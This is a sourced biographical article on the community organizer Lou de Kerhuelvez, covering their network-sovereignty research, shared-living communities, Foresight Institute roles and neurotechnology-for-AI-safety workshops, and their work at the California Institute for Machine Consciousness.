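# Lou de Kerhuelvez (Lou de K): professional biography

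## Research, community work and posts at the Foresight Institute

Lou de Kerhuelvez, who also goes by Lou de K, organizes scientific and political communities. They worked at the Foresight Institute, a US nonprofit, and hosted events for it in France. They now help run the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC). Event programs from 2023 use the name "Lou de Kerhuelvez", while their first-person profile on the Foresight Institute's site is titled *Lou Viquerat de Kerhuelvez*. In the profile, they call themselves an "avid salonnière", a host of salons, who organizes gatherings and gives "the occasional talk".

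Christine Peterson and the early nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, according to its *About* page. It funds and organizes work on early-stage technologies, mostly in biotechnology, nanotechnology, neurotechnology, computing and space. It awards the Feynman Prizes for nanotechnology, runs a one-year fellowship for young scientists and engineers, and holds Vision Weekend, a festival for its members, each year in both the United States and Europe.

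### Doctoral research

By the end of 2023 De Kerhuelvez was a doctoral candidate. Their Foresight Institute staff page gave the subject as "Network Sovereignties", with network states and coordi-nations as the examples, but listed no university, supervisor or earlier degree. The newer profile does not mention the doctorate, and neither profile lists any publications. Searches for a thesis under their name turn up none, so whether they finished the doctorate is unknown.

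The subject belongs to a small field that combines law and political theory with the study of blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep jointly, with no central owner). Primavera De Filippi, a legal scholar at the French national research center CNRS, set out the basic idea in a 2023 draft that appears in P2P Foundation's *Network Sovereignties*. De Filippi argued that blockchains let online communities manage money and other resources themselves, in systems that no state directly controls. The Global Governance Programme at the European University Institute has devoted a symposium to such communities, many of which now call themselves network states.

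That name comes from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He proposes that a like-minded online community buy land in several countries and eventually win diplomatic recognition from existing governments. De Filippi has done the most to develop a rival idea, the coordi-nation, in which networked communities govern their shared concerns without trying to become states.

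Supporters of both ideas debated them in May 2023 at Zuzalu, a two-month residential gathering of about 200 people in Montenegro. De Filippi and others ran a workshop there, followed by a public conference. Their working document, *Overthrowing the Network State with Coordi-Nations*, contains the program and the participants' notes. The writer Josh Davila summarized Srinivasan's recipe for a network state, and De Filippi responded with a recipe of the same length.

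| Step | Network state (Srinivasan) | Coordi-nation (De Filippi) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found a "startup society" online | Find a community of kinship |
| 2 | Organize it for collective action | Identify related communities |
| 3 | Build trust offline and a crypto-economy online | Encourage the communities to support one another |
| 4 | Crowdfund physical sites | Name a collective identity |
| 5 | Connect the sites digitally | Pool resources and manage them in common |
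| 6 | Take a census on a blockchain | Organize for collective action |
| 7 | Gain diplomatic recognition | Interweave the communities so that they depend on one another |

Srinivasan's plan ends in something like a new country, while De Filippi's leaves existing countries in place. De Filippi compares the nation state to a landlord that looks after infrastructure, property rights and physical safety, and the members of a coordi-nation to tenants who are spread over many territories and provide further services to one another.

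Much of the disagreement is about exit, the freedom to leave a society you dislike and start another. Davila objected that a startup is a poor model for a society, since shareholders hold power over everyone who works there. He also objected that Srinivasan wrote very little about how members would govern themselves. Noah Lee, who spoke at the conference about the Honduran charter city Próspera, argued that people who have seen government brutality need a way out. Laurence Ion, one of Zuzalu's organizers, wanted a place for medical trials that most governments prohibit, and thought a community could get one by offering its host country something in return, without claiming sovereignty.

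A member of the audience asked what would keep the communities together once their interests diverged. De Filippi pointed to step seven of the scheme, because interwoven communities find it harder to leave. This sits awkwardly with voluntary membership, since joining is easy but the stability of the whole depends on leaving being hard. The scheme is also untested, as De Filippi said that no community had yet completed all seven steps of either recipe.

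De Kerhuelvez spoke at the same conference on 17 May, in a twenty-minute panel on intentional communities (groups of people who choose to live together around shared aims). The other panelists were Jessy Kate Schingler, Oliver Sauter and Geneviève Renoir. The moderator asked how the coordi-nation idea could help their communities. Schingler compared their communities with De Filippi's recipe and saw that they had worked together in pairs but had never pooled resources at the center. De Kerhuelvez's answer was looser. According to the note-taker's short paraphrase, communities in different places can try out new ways of living, socializing and doing justice, and doing so makes people question how they usually do things. The communities need not share an objective. As paraphrased, this view is closer to that of the people who wanted many experiments than to that of those who wanted one model.

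The notes also record that Schingler was writing a doctorate with De Filippi. They contain nothing similar about De Kerhuelvez, and the overlap in subject does not establish that De Filippi supervised De Kerhuelvez.

### The Embassy Network and Feÿtopia

De Kerhuelvez was on that panel as a practitioner. According to Foresight's staff page, they are growing "a network of communities" through two projects, the Embassy Network and Feÿtopia.

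The Embassy Network is a group of shared houses that began in San Francisco. Shareable's *The Embassy Network Fosters a Multifaceted Approach to Shared Living* describes the network when it had three houses, and Schingler, Zarinah Agnew and about 18 others lived in one of them, Embassy SF. The Network State Atlas directory entry *Embassy Network* (2025) dates the network to 2012 and lists more than 500 residents, in houses in the United States, Puerto Rico, Canada, Costa Rica, Spain and Germany.

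At Zuzalu, the panel classed the network as a "proto" coordi-nation. Each house governed and financed itself. The houses shared a name and had taken some collective action, and volunteers ran an alternative justice program that anyone in the network could join. But residents budgeted together only within their own house, so the network fell short of De Filippi's fifth step. One idea for reaching it was a system of credits for nights spent in each other's rooms. There is no record of what De Kerhuelvez did in the network day to day, or of them holding a formal office in it.

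Feÿtopia grew out of the Embassy. The French architect Jessica Flore Angel was living at the San Francisco house in 2017 when she came across Château du Feÿ, a 17th-century château in Burgundy that had stood empty for nearly a decade. According to Château du Feÿ's *Our Story*, she and her family bought it to create a gathering place modelled on the Embassy. Angel told Mastic Lifestyle that Feÿtopia itself started thanks to the pandemic lockdown. It is a seasonal commune where artists, technologists, entrepreneurs and researchers, about 200 in all by Château du Feÿ's count, live and work together. It runs each year from November to April according to Angel, December to April according to Château du Feÿ, and January to May according to De Kerhuelvez.

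De Kerhuelvez calls Feÿtopia an "extitutional commune" in their profile, using an adjective from academic theory. In *Extitutional theory*, De Filippi and Marc Santolini use "institution" for the formal side of social life, made up of impersonal roles and codified rules, and "extitution" for the personal relationships that shape and sustain those rules. One of the Zuzalu workshop sessions drew the same distinction, placing rules and technology on the institutional side and rituals and patterns of behavior on the extitutional side. An extitutional commune is roughly one that pays deliberate attention to relationships and rituals. In practice this looks fairly informal. Feÿtopia's entry in the Second Renaissance directory mentions improvisation workshops, music jams and all-night philosophy discussions.

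Angel founded the place, and De Kerhuelvez describes their role as co-building the temporary commune each year. They work on its governance and coordination, "conflict transformation" and extitutionality. They were doing this work while studying self-governing communities for a doctorate.

### Job titles at Foresight

De Kerhuelvez held at least two titles at Foresight. "Director, Meta Projects" remains in the web address of the staff page, and "Program Director" appears in Live Forever Club's *Lou de Kerhuelvez* (2023), a longevity directory entry last updated on 9 December 2023. The entry links to the staff page at its "Meta Projects" address, so that date is the earliest firm evidence for both titles. "Director, Meta Projects" is probably the older one, since web addresses often keep a person's old title after it changes, but this is a guess.

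According to the staff page, De Kerhuelvez was to help build a global, decentralized scientific community around Foresight's aims. They hosted the DeSci Paris workshop and Vision Weekend Europe, and used media and conferences to promote the institute and Existential Hope, its program on futures worth working toward. The Live Forever Club entry also links them to TransVision Utrecht, a transhumanist conference held in January 2024. They are no longer on Foresight's staff list, which appears alongside the institute's 2024 accounts and so dates from 2025 at the earliest. There is no public record of when they left or whether they held any other post in between.

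### Vision Weekend 2022 and the route to Foresight

The earliest dated record of De Kerhuelvez at Foresight is a talk at Vision Weekend Europe 2022, *The Foresight Institute 2.0 @ Vision Weekend France 2022*. The event took place on 18–20 November at Château du Feÿ, the home of Feÿtopia. Foresight planned the first day as a survey of current technology and the second as a discussion of how to steer it toward better futures. De Kerhuelvez is the talk's only credited speaker, and Foresight put the recording online without a summary or transcript.

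Foresight published a single list of sessions for the French weekend and its American counterpart, held in San Francisco two weeks later. One session, "Prototyping Foresight 2.0", is very likely this talk. Another, "From Institutions to Extitutions", is close to De Kerhuelvez's research. However, the list doesn't show who spoke at each session, and De Filippi's circle worked on the same subject, so De Kerhuelvez may not have given it.

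De Kerhuelvez has not said publicly how they came to Foresight, and neither has the institute. The shared venue suggests a route through the Feÿ community, and Foresight would be unlikely to ask a stranger to give a talk about the institute's own next version. De Kerhuelvez may have met Foresight's staff when the institute came to the château, but they may also have already been working for Foresight and proposed the château as a venue. The venue alone proves little, because a company rents out the building from May to November for events whose values it shares, and Foresight could have booked it like any other client. Le Figaro's *Jessica, 32 ans*, a profile of Angel, mentions another group that had come there to discuss artificial intelligence, art and blockchains.

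### DeSci Paris and Vision Weekend 2023

Decentralized science, or DeSci, is a movement to fund and publish research through open online networks, often built on blockchains. It suited de Kerhuelvez, who had studied network governance. The Foresight Institute invited applications in its *Foresight June Newsletter* (2023) for the second DeSci Paris, a workshop it organized with the CNRS on 15 and 16 July 2023. The workshop was part of a larger conference, Funding the Commons Paris, at Sorbonne Université's Campus des Cordeliers.

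The program in Foresight Institute's *DeSci Workshop Paris* devoted the first day to mapping scientific fields. Participants worked with "tech trees", diagrams of how advances depend on earlier ones, and "discourse graphs", which link questions to claims and evidence. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, and Trent McConaghy explained the origins of tech trees. Martin Karlsson then showed how to draft them quickly with large language models and led an afternoon session in which participants built their own. Other groups worked on trees for biotechnology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology.

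De Kerhuelvez hosted the event for Foresight. Late on the first morning, they also joined Duettmann, Marina Markezic and Oksana Stanevich for a 35-minute panel on the ethics and regulation of decentralized science. The program has no abstract for the panel. On the second day, Josh Bates led a workshop that explored the same theme in more detail, covering the ethical problems of changing who owns research and the risks of handing scientific processes to blockchains and AI.

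The rest of the second day was an "unconference" on the state of the movement. David Chavalarias of the CNRS spoke on the risks and opportunities of decentralization. Vincent Weisser took participants through VitaDAO, a "BioDAO", which is an online organization that funds biological research and whose members govern it through blockchain-based rules. Niklas Rindtorff had scientists package their own computational biology tools so that others could reproduce the results.

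Four months later, on 17–19 November 2023, Foresight held Vision Weekend Europe at Château du Feÿ again. Guests could attend by day or book a room in the château, and junior researchers could apply for cheaper places. According to the staff page, de Kerhuelvez hosted the weekend. Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2023* recordings include panels on longevity, molecular machines, neurotechnology and space, and a talk by McConaghy on AI, blockchains and brain-computer interfaces. The recording titles do not list de Kerhuelvez as a speaker.

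## Talks on AI alignment and the neurotechnology program

### The TransVision talk and the London Futurists podcast

Two months after the 2023 Vision Weekend, De Kerhuelvez gave a talk called "AGI Alignment: Challenges and Hope" at TransVision, a conference on transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. The conference took place in Utrecht on 20 and 21 January 2024. The French Association for Transhumanism and London Futurists organized it together, according to Coeurnelle's (2024) invitation, *TransVision Utrecht 2024 (january, 20-21)*. Other speakers included David Pearce, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, who was then at Oxford's Future of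 Humanity Institute.

No recording or transcript of the talk appears to be public. David Wood, who chairs London Futurists, heard it in Utrecht and invited De Kerhuelvez onto the podcast he hosts with Calum Chace. London Futurists released the 35-minute audio episode, "AGI alignment: the case for hope, with Lou de K", on 22 March 2024 without a transcript. The accompanying notes, a short introduction and a list of links, indicate the topics but not who raised them or what anyone thought of them, so they can't establish De Kerhuelvez's views.

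About half of the links concern AI and its dangers. They include Tim Urban's popular essay on superintelligence, a long academic survey of alignment research, and Pope Francis's warning about AI and peace. One link explains the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very capable system need not be kind. Two others lead to the "shoggoth" meme, which depicts a language model as a monster behind a smiley-face mask. Another leads to an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on "multi-multi alignment", the problem of aligning many AI systems with many people who want different things. One link goes to the principles Anthropic was then using to train its Claude models.

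The rest of the list is closer to De Kerhuelvez's other work. It has links on decentralized science, Srinivasan's network state, De Filippi's coordi-nations and an upcoming DeSci event in London. It also includes a talk on machine consciousness by Joscha Bach, with whom De Kerhuelvez now works at CIMC, and quotations from the poet Lucille Clifton.

None of the links leads to a work on connecting brains to computers or copying brains into software. The podcast covered that subject a week later with a different guest, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who had attended a Foresight workshop on it in 2023.

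### Why Foresight treats neurotechnology as AI safety

Whole brain emulation (WBE) would reproduce a particular brain in software, in enough detail that the software behaves as the brain would. At Foresight's 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that a working emulation of a human brain should start out with that person's values, so programmers would not have to specify them, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The emulation's values would be only as good as the person's. Avramidou also looked at how those values might drift later, since emulations could copy themselves and natural selection would then act on the copies.

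The case for WBE also depends on timing. Earlier discussions generally assumed that WBE was far off. By 2023 many people expected AGI sooner than before, and some asked whether a concerted effort could bring WBE forward, so that human-like software might offset the risk from AGI that does not share human values. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), this plan makes sense only if AGI is not extremely close, if a concerted effort can greatly speed up WBE, and if rushing does not create new risks or ethical problems.

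Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read from or write to the nervous system and connect it to a computer, would also help with alignment. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* page for the 2025 meeting describes neurotechnology as a source of tools for people "to better collaborate or compete with AI systems". Better interfaces might make people more capable, including those working on alignment, and might also carry more information about what people want. Developers now often train AI on human ratings of its answers, which convey little information. At the 2023 workshop, Tamuz Hod argued for higher-bandwidth feedback.

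One of the 2023 working groups acknowledged that hardly anyone had tested such ideas. It proposed treating the choice between them as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Under the "upper confidence bound" rule, the gambler plays the machine with the highest plausible payoff, calculated as its average so far plus a bonus for uncertainty that shrinks as the gambler learns more about it. The gambler therefore tries the less-played machines too, and gradually abandons the bad ones. For BCIs, this would mean starting with many experiments in parallel, each costing less than $1 million, and narrowing them down as results came in. The group expected the first round to take less than six months.

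In 2024 the workshop participants compared four routes to safer AI and made rough numerical estimates for each. The table uses the estimates from Naveen Rao's report on the meeting, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024).

| Route | Method | Estimated cost | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation | Map a brain's wiring in detail and turn the map into a working model | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
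| Lo-fi emulation | Train a model on recordings of brain activity and behavior | $20 million or more for a mouse, $1–2 billion for a human | 4 years for a mouse, 7 for a human |
| BCIs | Build fast two-way connections between brains and computers | Over $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| Prosocial AI | Use the neuroscience of empathy and self-modeling to design cooperative AI | $1 million | 3 years |

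Rao warns that these are ballpark figures, and they don't all agree. The summary gives seven years for a lo-fi model of a human, while the working group on lo-fi emulation allowed up to 20 for a comprehensive one. I would not put much weight on any single number.

The gap between the two kinds of emulation comes from how much each has to measure. Hi-fi emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring. Daniel Berger of Harvard described a map of one cubic millimeter of human cortex that took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain is about a million times larger than that sample. Even a complete map may not be enough. Barry Bentley told the 2023 workshop that in the worm *C. elegans*, synapses (the junctions between neurons) link only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Lo-fi emulation largely does without such a map. Catalin Mitelut of New York University planned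 to record rodents' brain activity and behavior for long periods and train a model to predict both, much as a language model predicts the next word.

By showing how human cognition works, this research might also help developers build AGI sooner, before anyone can make it safe. The participants in 2023 discussed that risk. According to the Foresight Institute report, though, the same research would help with safety. Emulated people could help solve the alignment problem, WBE could provide new ways to supervise AI systems, and a better understanding of the mind might make it easier to align machines with it.

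The reply gives good reasons to want WBE, but it doesn't show that the benefits would arrive before the harm. Findings about how the brain learns could reach AI developers before the project is finished, whereas an emulated person can help only once it has succeeded. Lisa Thiergart, who spoke on alignment at the 2023 workshop, had just cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. A ten-year hi-fi project would finish too late on that estimate. Lo-fi emulation has a better chance of being ready in time, but its supporters still have to show that a model trained on recordings keeps a person's values in situations the recordings don't cover.

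### Who ran the program

Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, and Sandberg chaired the first workshop, which brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire on 22 and 23 May 2023. Duettmann's foreword to the 2024 report mentions only Sandberg as chair, but the 2023 report names both on its cover. Sandberg had written the 2008 roadmap for WBE with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The participants voted on one another's project proposals. A survey of brain imaging methods won the first prize of $3,000, a plan to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons won $2,000, and the group working on BCIs for AI safety won $1,000.

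Duettmann and Sandberg also chaired the second workshop, held on 21 and 22 May 2024 at Lighthaven in Berkeley, California. More than sixty people took part. Shift + Alt Events' *Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* describes an outside company's work on the event. Duettmann gave the introduction at the 2025 workshop in San Francisco, where the speakers included the neuroscientist Ed Boyden and Viren Jain of Google Research.

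According to the biographies in both workshop reports, Duettmann directed Foresight's neurotechnology program, along with its programs on molecular machines, biotechnology, space and "intelligent cooperation".

Foresight also launched AI safety grants in 2023, with neurotechnology as one of the areas they fund, and by 2025 it was giving $5 million a year to neurotechnology for safe AI, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop*. In 2024 it proposed a $20 million program of fast grants and a grand prize for WBE, and announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. Rao lists Niamh Peren, Foresight's chief of strategy, as the contact for donors and advisers. Peren is almost certainly the "niamh" who spoke about WBE and Foresight's support for it at Devcon, an Ethereum developer conference, in November 2024, though the conference archive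 gives only the first name (niamh, 2024, *Neurons to Networks*).

### De Kerhuelvez's part

De Kerhuelvez is not on the participant lists in the 2023 and 2024 reports, or on Foresight's web pages for the three workshops. But the lists are incomplete, so a missing name is weak evidence of absence. Isaak Freeman, Guillermo Vale and Rao joined working groups in Berkeley, but none of them is on the 2024 report's list. Foresight Institute's web page for the workshop, *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, lists Lydia La Roux of Foresight, who is missing from the report. Even Peren is on neither list.

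Descriptions of De Kerhuelvez's own job are better evidence. The Live Forever Club entry does not list neurotechnology among their duties, and the neurotechnology program is not one of the three main projects on their Foresight Institute profile. Duettmann was Foresight's program director for neurotechnology in both 2023 and 2024, the years for which De Kerhuelvez's title of "Program Director" is on record, and there is no evidence that De Kerhuelvez shared the post or took it over. De Kerhuelvez's title is easy to misread because it doesn't specify a program.

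It is unclear whether Foresight Institute held a neurotechnology workshop in 2026. The only upcoming workshop listed on its *Neurotechnology* page is about AI for science.

De Kerhuelvez hosted Vision Weekend Europe 2023, which included a panel on brain emulation with Sandberg, the economist Robin Hanson, Bradley Love and Brett Kagan. The panelists discussed expansion microscopy, a way of imaging neurons, and the difficulty of mapping the brain, according to Foresight Institute Radio's *Vision Weekend France*. De Kerhuelvez may not have chosen the panel's topic or speakers.

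De Kerhuelvez is more likely to have worked on neurotechnology at LabWeek Field Building, a conference in June 2024 at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary city in Healdsburg, California. The technology company Protocol Labs started the conference, and Foresight curated it. *LabWeek*, Protocol Labs' invitation, lists four tracks: neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation; biotechnology and longevity; cooperation between humans and AI; and virtual and augmented reality. The side topics included governance and decentralized science, both specialties of De Kerhuelvez. De Kerhuelvez has also started a grant program with Edge City, the organization behind Edge Esmeralda.

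The neurotechnology track opened on 10 June with an afternoon of talks. LabWeek's *Neurotech & AI Day 1* lists Sumner Norman on the history and future of the field, Andrew Payne on mapping the circuits of whole mammalian brains, and Adam Marblestone on research organizations that could take on such work. The next evening, according to LabWeek's *Neurotech Evenings*, Mitelut began a series of small workshops on lo-fi emulation. For the closing session on 15 June, the organizers planned to use a language model to extract proposals for prizes, companies and research organizations, which selected participants would then rate. De Kerhuelvez is not known to have spoken at LabWeek or organized any of it, but the invitation does not name Foresight's curators, and De Kerhuelvez may have been one of them.

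## Machine consciousness, grants and the present role

### The post at CIMC

De Kerhuelvez now works on minds that people might build from scratch. Their Foresight Institute profile lists the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), Shift Grants and the yearly commune at Feÿtopia as their three main projects. They write about CIMC as "we" but give no job title. According to Deep Tech Week's entry *California Institute for Machine Consciousness*, last indexed on 13 May 2026, they manage the institute's programs and sit on its board of directors.

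Deep Tech Week organizes technology events and is not part of CIMC. Its entry reads like a staff page, with phrases such as "Vision and Direction lead", so the information probably came from CIMC. CIMC's own event pages show that De Kerhuelvez has led a public discussion for it, but they don't mention the board.

Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who previously worked at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard, is the "Vision and Direction lead" and a director. The entry lists two researchers, Hikari Sorensen in computational philosophy and Franz Hildebrandt-Harangozó in philosophy. Sorensen studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard and used machine learning to design proteins for gene therapy before joining CIMC in April 2025, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Hikari Sorensen*. The businessman Jim Rutt was chairman when the institute launched and is now chairman emeritus.

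CIMC's founding date is less clear than its launch date. The project was named and public by the time of Foresight's Vision Weekend US 2024, where Bach gave a talk about the institute; the recording is on Foresight Institute's *Joscha Bach* page. The inaugural event was a conversation between Bach and the physicist Stephen Wolfram at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. Tech Jobs for Good's *Conscious AI Meetup w/ Stephen Wolfram* dates it to 29 May 2025, while Deep Tech Week puts the launch on 30 May. The 2024 talk links CIMC to Foresight, but nothing shows that De Kerhuelvez arranged it.

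Managing programs probably includes the salons, free public discussions in San Francisco. De Kerhuelvez and Bach led one of them, CIMC's *Conscious AI Meetup* on "AI and Existential Hope", no later than 9 July 2025, and 161 people attended. Existential Hope is also the name of the Foresight program that De Kerhuelvez used to promote. The questions in the invitation included whether AI would destroy human agency and what kind of AI people would want to build for their children. Other salons drew more people, including 367 at CIMC's *Conscious AI Meetup w/ Stephen Wolfram* and 291 at CIMC's *Machine Consciousness Salon* with the British artist Grayson Perry, who had just spent three weeks studying Silicon Valley's tech culture for a television series.

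CIMC also invites outside researchers to submit proposals, and it publicized a symposium on machine consciousness in Burlingame, California, in April 2026. It scheduled its own conference, *MC0001*, for 29–31 May 2026 at Lighthaven, where Foresight had held its 2024 workshop on brain emulation. The planned subjects were theory, engineering, ethics and governance, and art. De Kerhuelvez's role in the conference and the calls for proposals is undocumented, though whoever manages programs would normally handle both.

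### The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis

CIMC's research starts from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. If this is right, a computer could in principle have the same mental states as a brain. The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis adds a proposal about what consciousness does. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper*, published in 2026, describes consciousness as a pattern that involves second-order perception, maximizing coherence, and a system that organizes itself as it develops. Bach and Sorensen wrote an essay on the hypothesis, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach delivers "The Machine Consciousness Hypothesis" at Future Day 2026*. De Kerhuelvez did not co-write it.

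*Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025), a paper from CIMC, distinguishes consciousness from the mind and the self. The mind holds a system's representations of the world. The self is a model within the mind that represents the system as an agent. Consciousness is second-order perception, the awareness that perception is going on. A camera with the right software can detect a cup, but a person looking at a cup usually also has a sense of being there and seeing it. The hypothesis concerns this additional awareness.

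Coherence is agreement among a mind's many partial models. When you sit in a stationary train and the train beside you pulls away, what you see suggests that you are moving, but your sense of balance suggests that you aren't, until your mind settles on one account. In Bach's view, consciousness constantly reconciles models in this way, and Fitz compares conscious attention to the conductor of an orchestra. Second-order perception would help because a system that represents its own perceiving can more easily notice when its models disagree.

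Bach also holds that consciousness comes before complex thought. In this view, which he calls the Genesis Hypothesis, consciousness is the learning process by which a living brain first builds a coherent model of the world and of itself. That would explain CIMC's interest in systems that grow their own structure. One of its research directions is neural cellular automata, grids of simple cells that all follow the same small neural network and can form patterns without central control.

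### How CIMC would test the hypothesis

Bach rejects any test of consciousness based on behavior alone. Language models, for example, learn from human writing, which is full of talk about feelings, so they can produce such talk whether or not they feel anything. In a comment on CIMC's *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium* announcement, signed by an instance of Anthropic's model Claude, the writer reports caring about the question of machine consciousness but being unable to tell whether this is morally relevant or "just what a sophisticated language model would output".

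CIMC therefore wants to build systems and examine what happens inside them. Fitz's proposed experiment starts with a miniature physical world in the form of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to a simple rule about their neighbors. Very simple rules can produce patterns that nobody can predict without running every step, but some regions are regular enough for a small model to forecast. Fitz would put many small neural networks into this world. Each would receive input only from its own surroundings, predict what comes next, and exchange imperfect messages with the others.

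The networks would need a shared description of their world to understand one another. Fitz expects this description to eventually include the group itself, forming a collective self-model that nobody programmed. He adds to the hypothesis by suggesting that consciousness comes from communication between models and that modeling the world is not enough by itself.

Fitz proposes four measurements:

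- *Integration* (Φ) is how much information the parts of the system share.
- *Reflexivity* (R) is the proportion of predictions that refer to other predictions. If 200 out of 1,000 predictions are about what other networks will predict, R is 0.2.
- *Temporal persistence* (T) is how closely the system's internal state at one time correlates with its state later.
- *Causal efficacy* (E) is how much a change in the system's representations alters what the system does next.

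If the networks communicate and predict well but never form a model of the group, that would count strongly against Fitz's account of where self-models come from. Success would be harder to interpret. A group of weather models that forecast one another's errors would score above zero on reflexivity, but few people would call it conscious. High scores on all four measures would be more impressive, but they would still show only that the system has a certain organization. Concluding from this that it has experiences would require assuming functionalism.

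### Objections and replies

*Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience* (2024) disputes that step. It argues that because experience is private to whoever has it, no observation could refute a claim that a machine is conscious, which makes the claim unscientific. The paper also objects that theories of machine consciousness depend on philosophical assumptions that experiments cannot prove.

Fitz answers a similar complaint, that new theories of consciousness make no testable predictions. He argues that a theory can be valuable before it predicts anything new, because it can explain scattered facts together. His example is Newton's theory of gravity, which at first predicted the planets' positions no more accurately than some older methods.

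The comparison with Newton's theory doesn't answer the objection to the hypothesis, because astronomers could check that theory against planets everyone could see, whereas nobody can observe whether a machine is having an experience. Bach's framework allows a better reply, which is to start with people, who can report what they experience. He treats human consciousness as a biological version of the same process, so researchers could check whether second-order perception and greater coherence appear when people report being aware of something and disappear when they don't. If the pattern failed in humans, there would be little reason to look for it in machines, so the hypothesis is falsifiable to that extent. Extending a successful result to computers would still require functionalism, and the objection still applies to that step.

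The best-known argument against functionalism about computers is John Searle's Chinese room. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces replies good enough to fool a native speaker. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding, because the person still doesn't understand Chinese. One reply is that the whole system, including the rulebook, does understand it. Fitz concedes that none of the standard replies is decisive. CIMC seems comfortable discussing the problem in public, since its *Conscious AI Meetup* on "intuition pumps" covered Searle's room and similar thought experiments.

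On the other side, the philosopher David Chalmers imagines gradually replacing a brain's neurons with silicon parts that do exactly the same work. The person would behave and talk as before. If their experience changed drastically, they would be unable to notice, which Chalmers finds implausible. He concludes that any two systems with the same fine-grained causal structure have the same experiences. Ned Block and other critics reply that he assumes the point in dispute.

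Even if Chalmers is right, his argument supports WBE better than it supports CIMC's program. People who copied a whole brain would not need to know which details produce consciousness. CIMC would build a new system that shares only a general pattern with the brain, so it has to identify which pattern produces consciousness. A mind built from scratch would also have no original person whose values it could inherit, which matters for safety.

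Functionalists don't agree on the pattern either. In *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, a paper from the Burlingame symposium, Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee (2026) also think artificial consciousness may be possible, but only with a model of a body and its world that guides action and learns from the results. Fitz's networks, which predict patterns and communicate with one another, might not meet that condition.

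### Shift Grants

De Kerhuelvez's other new project is Shift Grants, which they started with Edge City, the organizer of Edge Esmeralda, to fund work in the spirit of d/acc (decentralized, democratic, differential, defensive acceleration). Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced defensive acceleration in a November 2023 essay and developed the idea in a second essay in January 2025, according to Gitcoin's *d/acc Market Map*. He argues for speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it. Better air filters are an example, since they protect people from a new virus and are hard to turn into a weapon.

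SHIFT Grants' *Interest Form* was online by 18 March 2025. It covers six fields: biosecurity, cyber defense, information resilience, physical resilience, neurotechnology and social technology. It offers "$200K+ in initial funding", probably the total for all projects, though the wording is ambiguous.

Applications for Shift Grants had not yet opened when the form appeared, and there is no public record of any recipients. Edge City's *Announcing Our First Inflection Grantees* lists the winners of a separate program, including a 15-year-old who is designing an inhaler for damaged lung cells. Those awards are easy to confuse with Shift Grants.

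There is no evidence of a formal tie between Shift Grants and Foresight. The two share an interest in neurotechnology, and De Kerhuelvez describes Shift Grants on Foresight's website, but the program's only named partner is Edge City.

In the long term, De Kerhuelvez wants Shift Grants to become a "Science & Tech Department" within temporary "pop-up" cities like Edge Esmeralda. They say this vision aligns with "Network Nations", a term that appears to be related to De Filippi's coordi-nations. A shared research fund would be one way for scattered communities to pool resources, which is the step in De Filippi's recipe that the Embassy Network never reached. The program may therefore be an attempt to put the subject of De Kerhuelvez's doctorate into practice, though they have not described it that way.

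### Leaving Foresight's staff

De Kerhuelvez's profile on Foresight's website does not show that they still work there, because the "People" section it belongs to also includes outside speakers. Bach's page has the same layout, a short biography followed by a recorded talk, and describes him as a vice president at another organization, AI Foundation. De Kerhuelvez's older page, by contrast, described their duties for Foresight Institute.

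Foresight Institute's team list is a better guide to who works there now. In June 2026, it did not include De Kerhuelvez and still listed Allison Duettmann as chief executive. By November, Christine Peterson had become interim president, Duettmann was listed as a board director, and De Kerhuelvez was still not listed among the staff.

The last dated evidence of their employment at Foresight is the Live Forever Club entry of 9 December 2023, so they probably left between then and June 2026. They had begun working for CIMC by July 2025 and may have left Foresight by then. But they had combined the Foresight job with Feÿtopia and a doctorate, so they could have worked for both Foresight and CIMC for a while.
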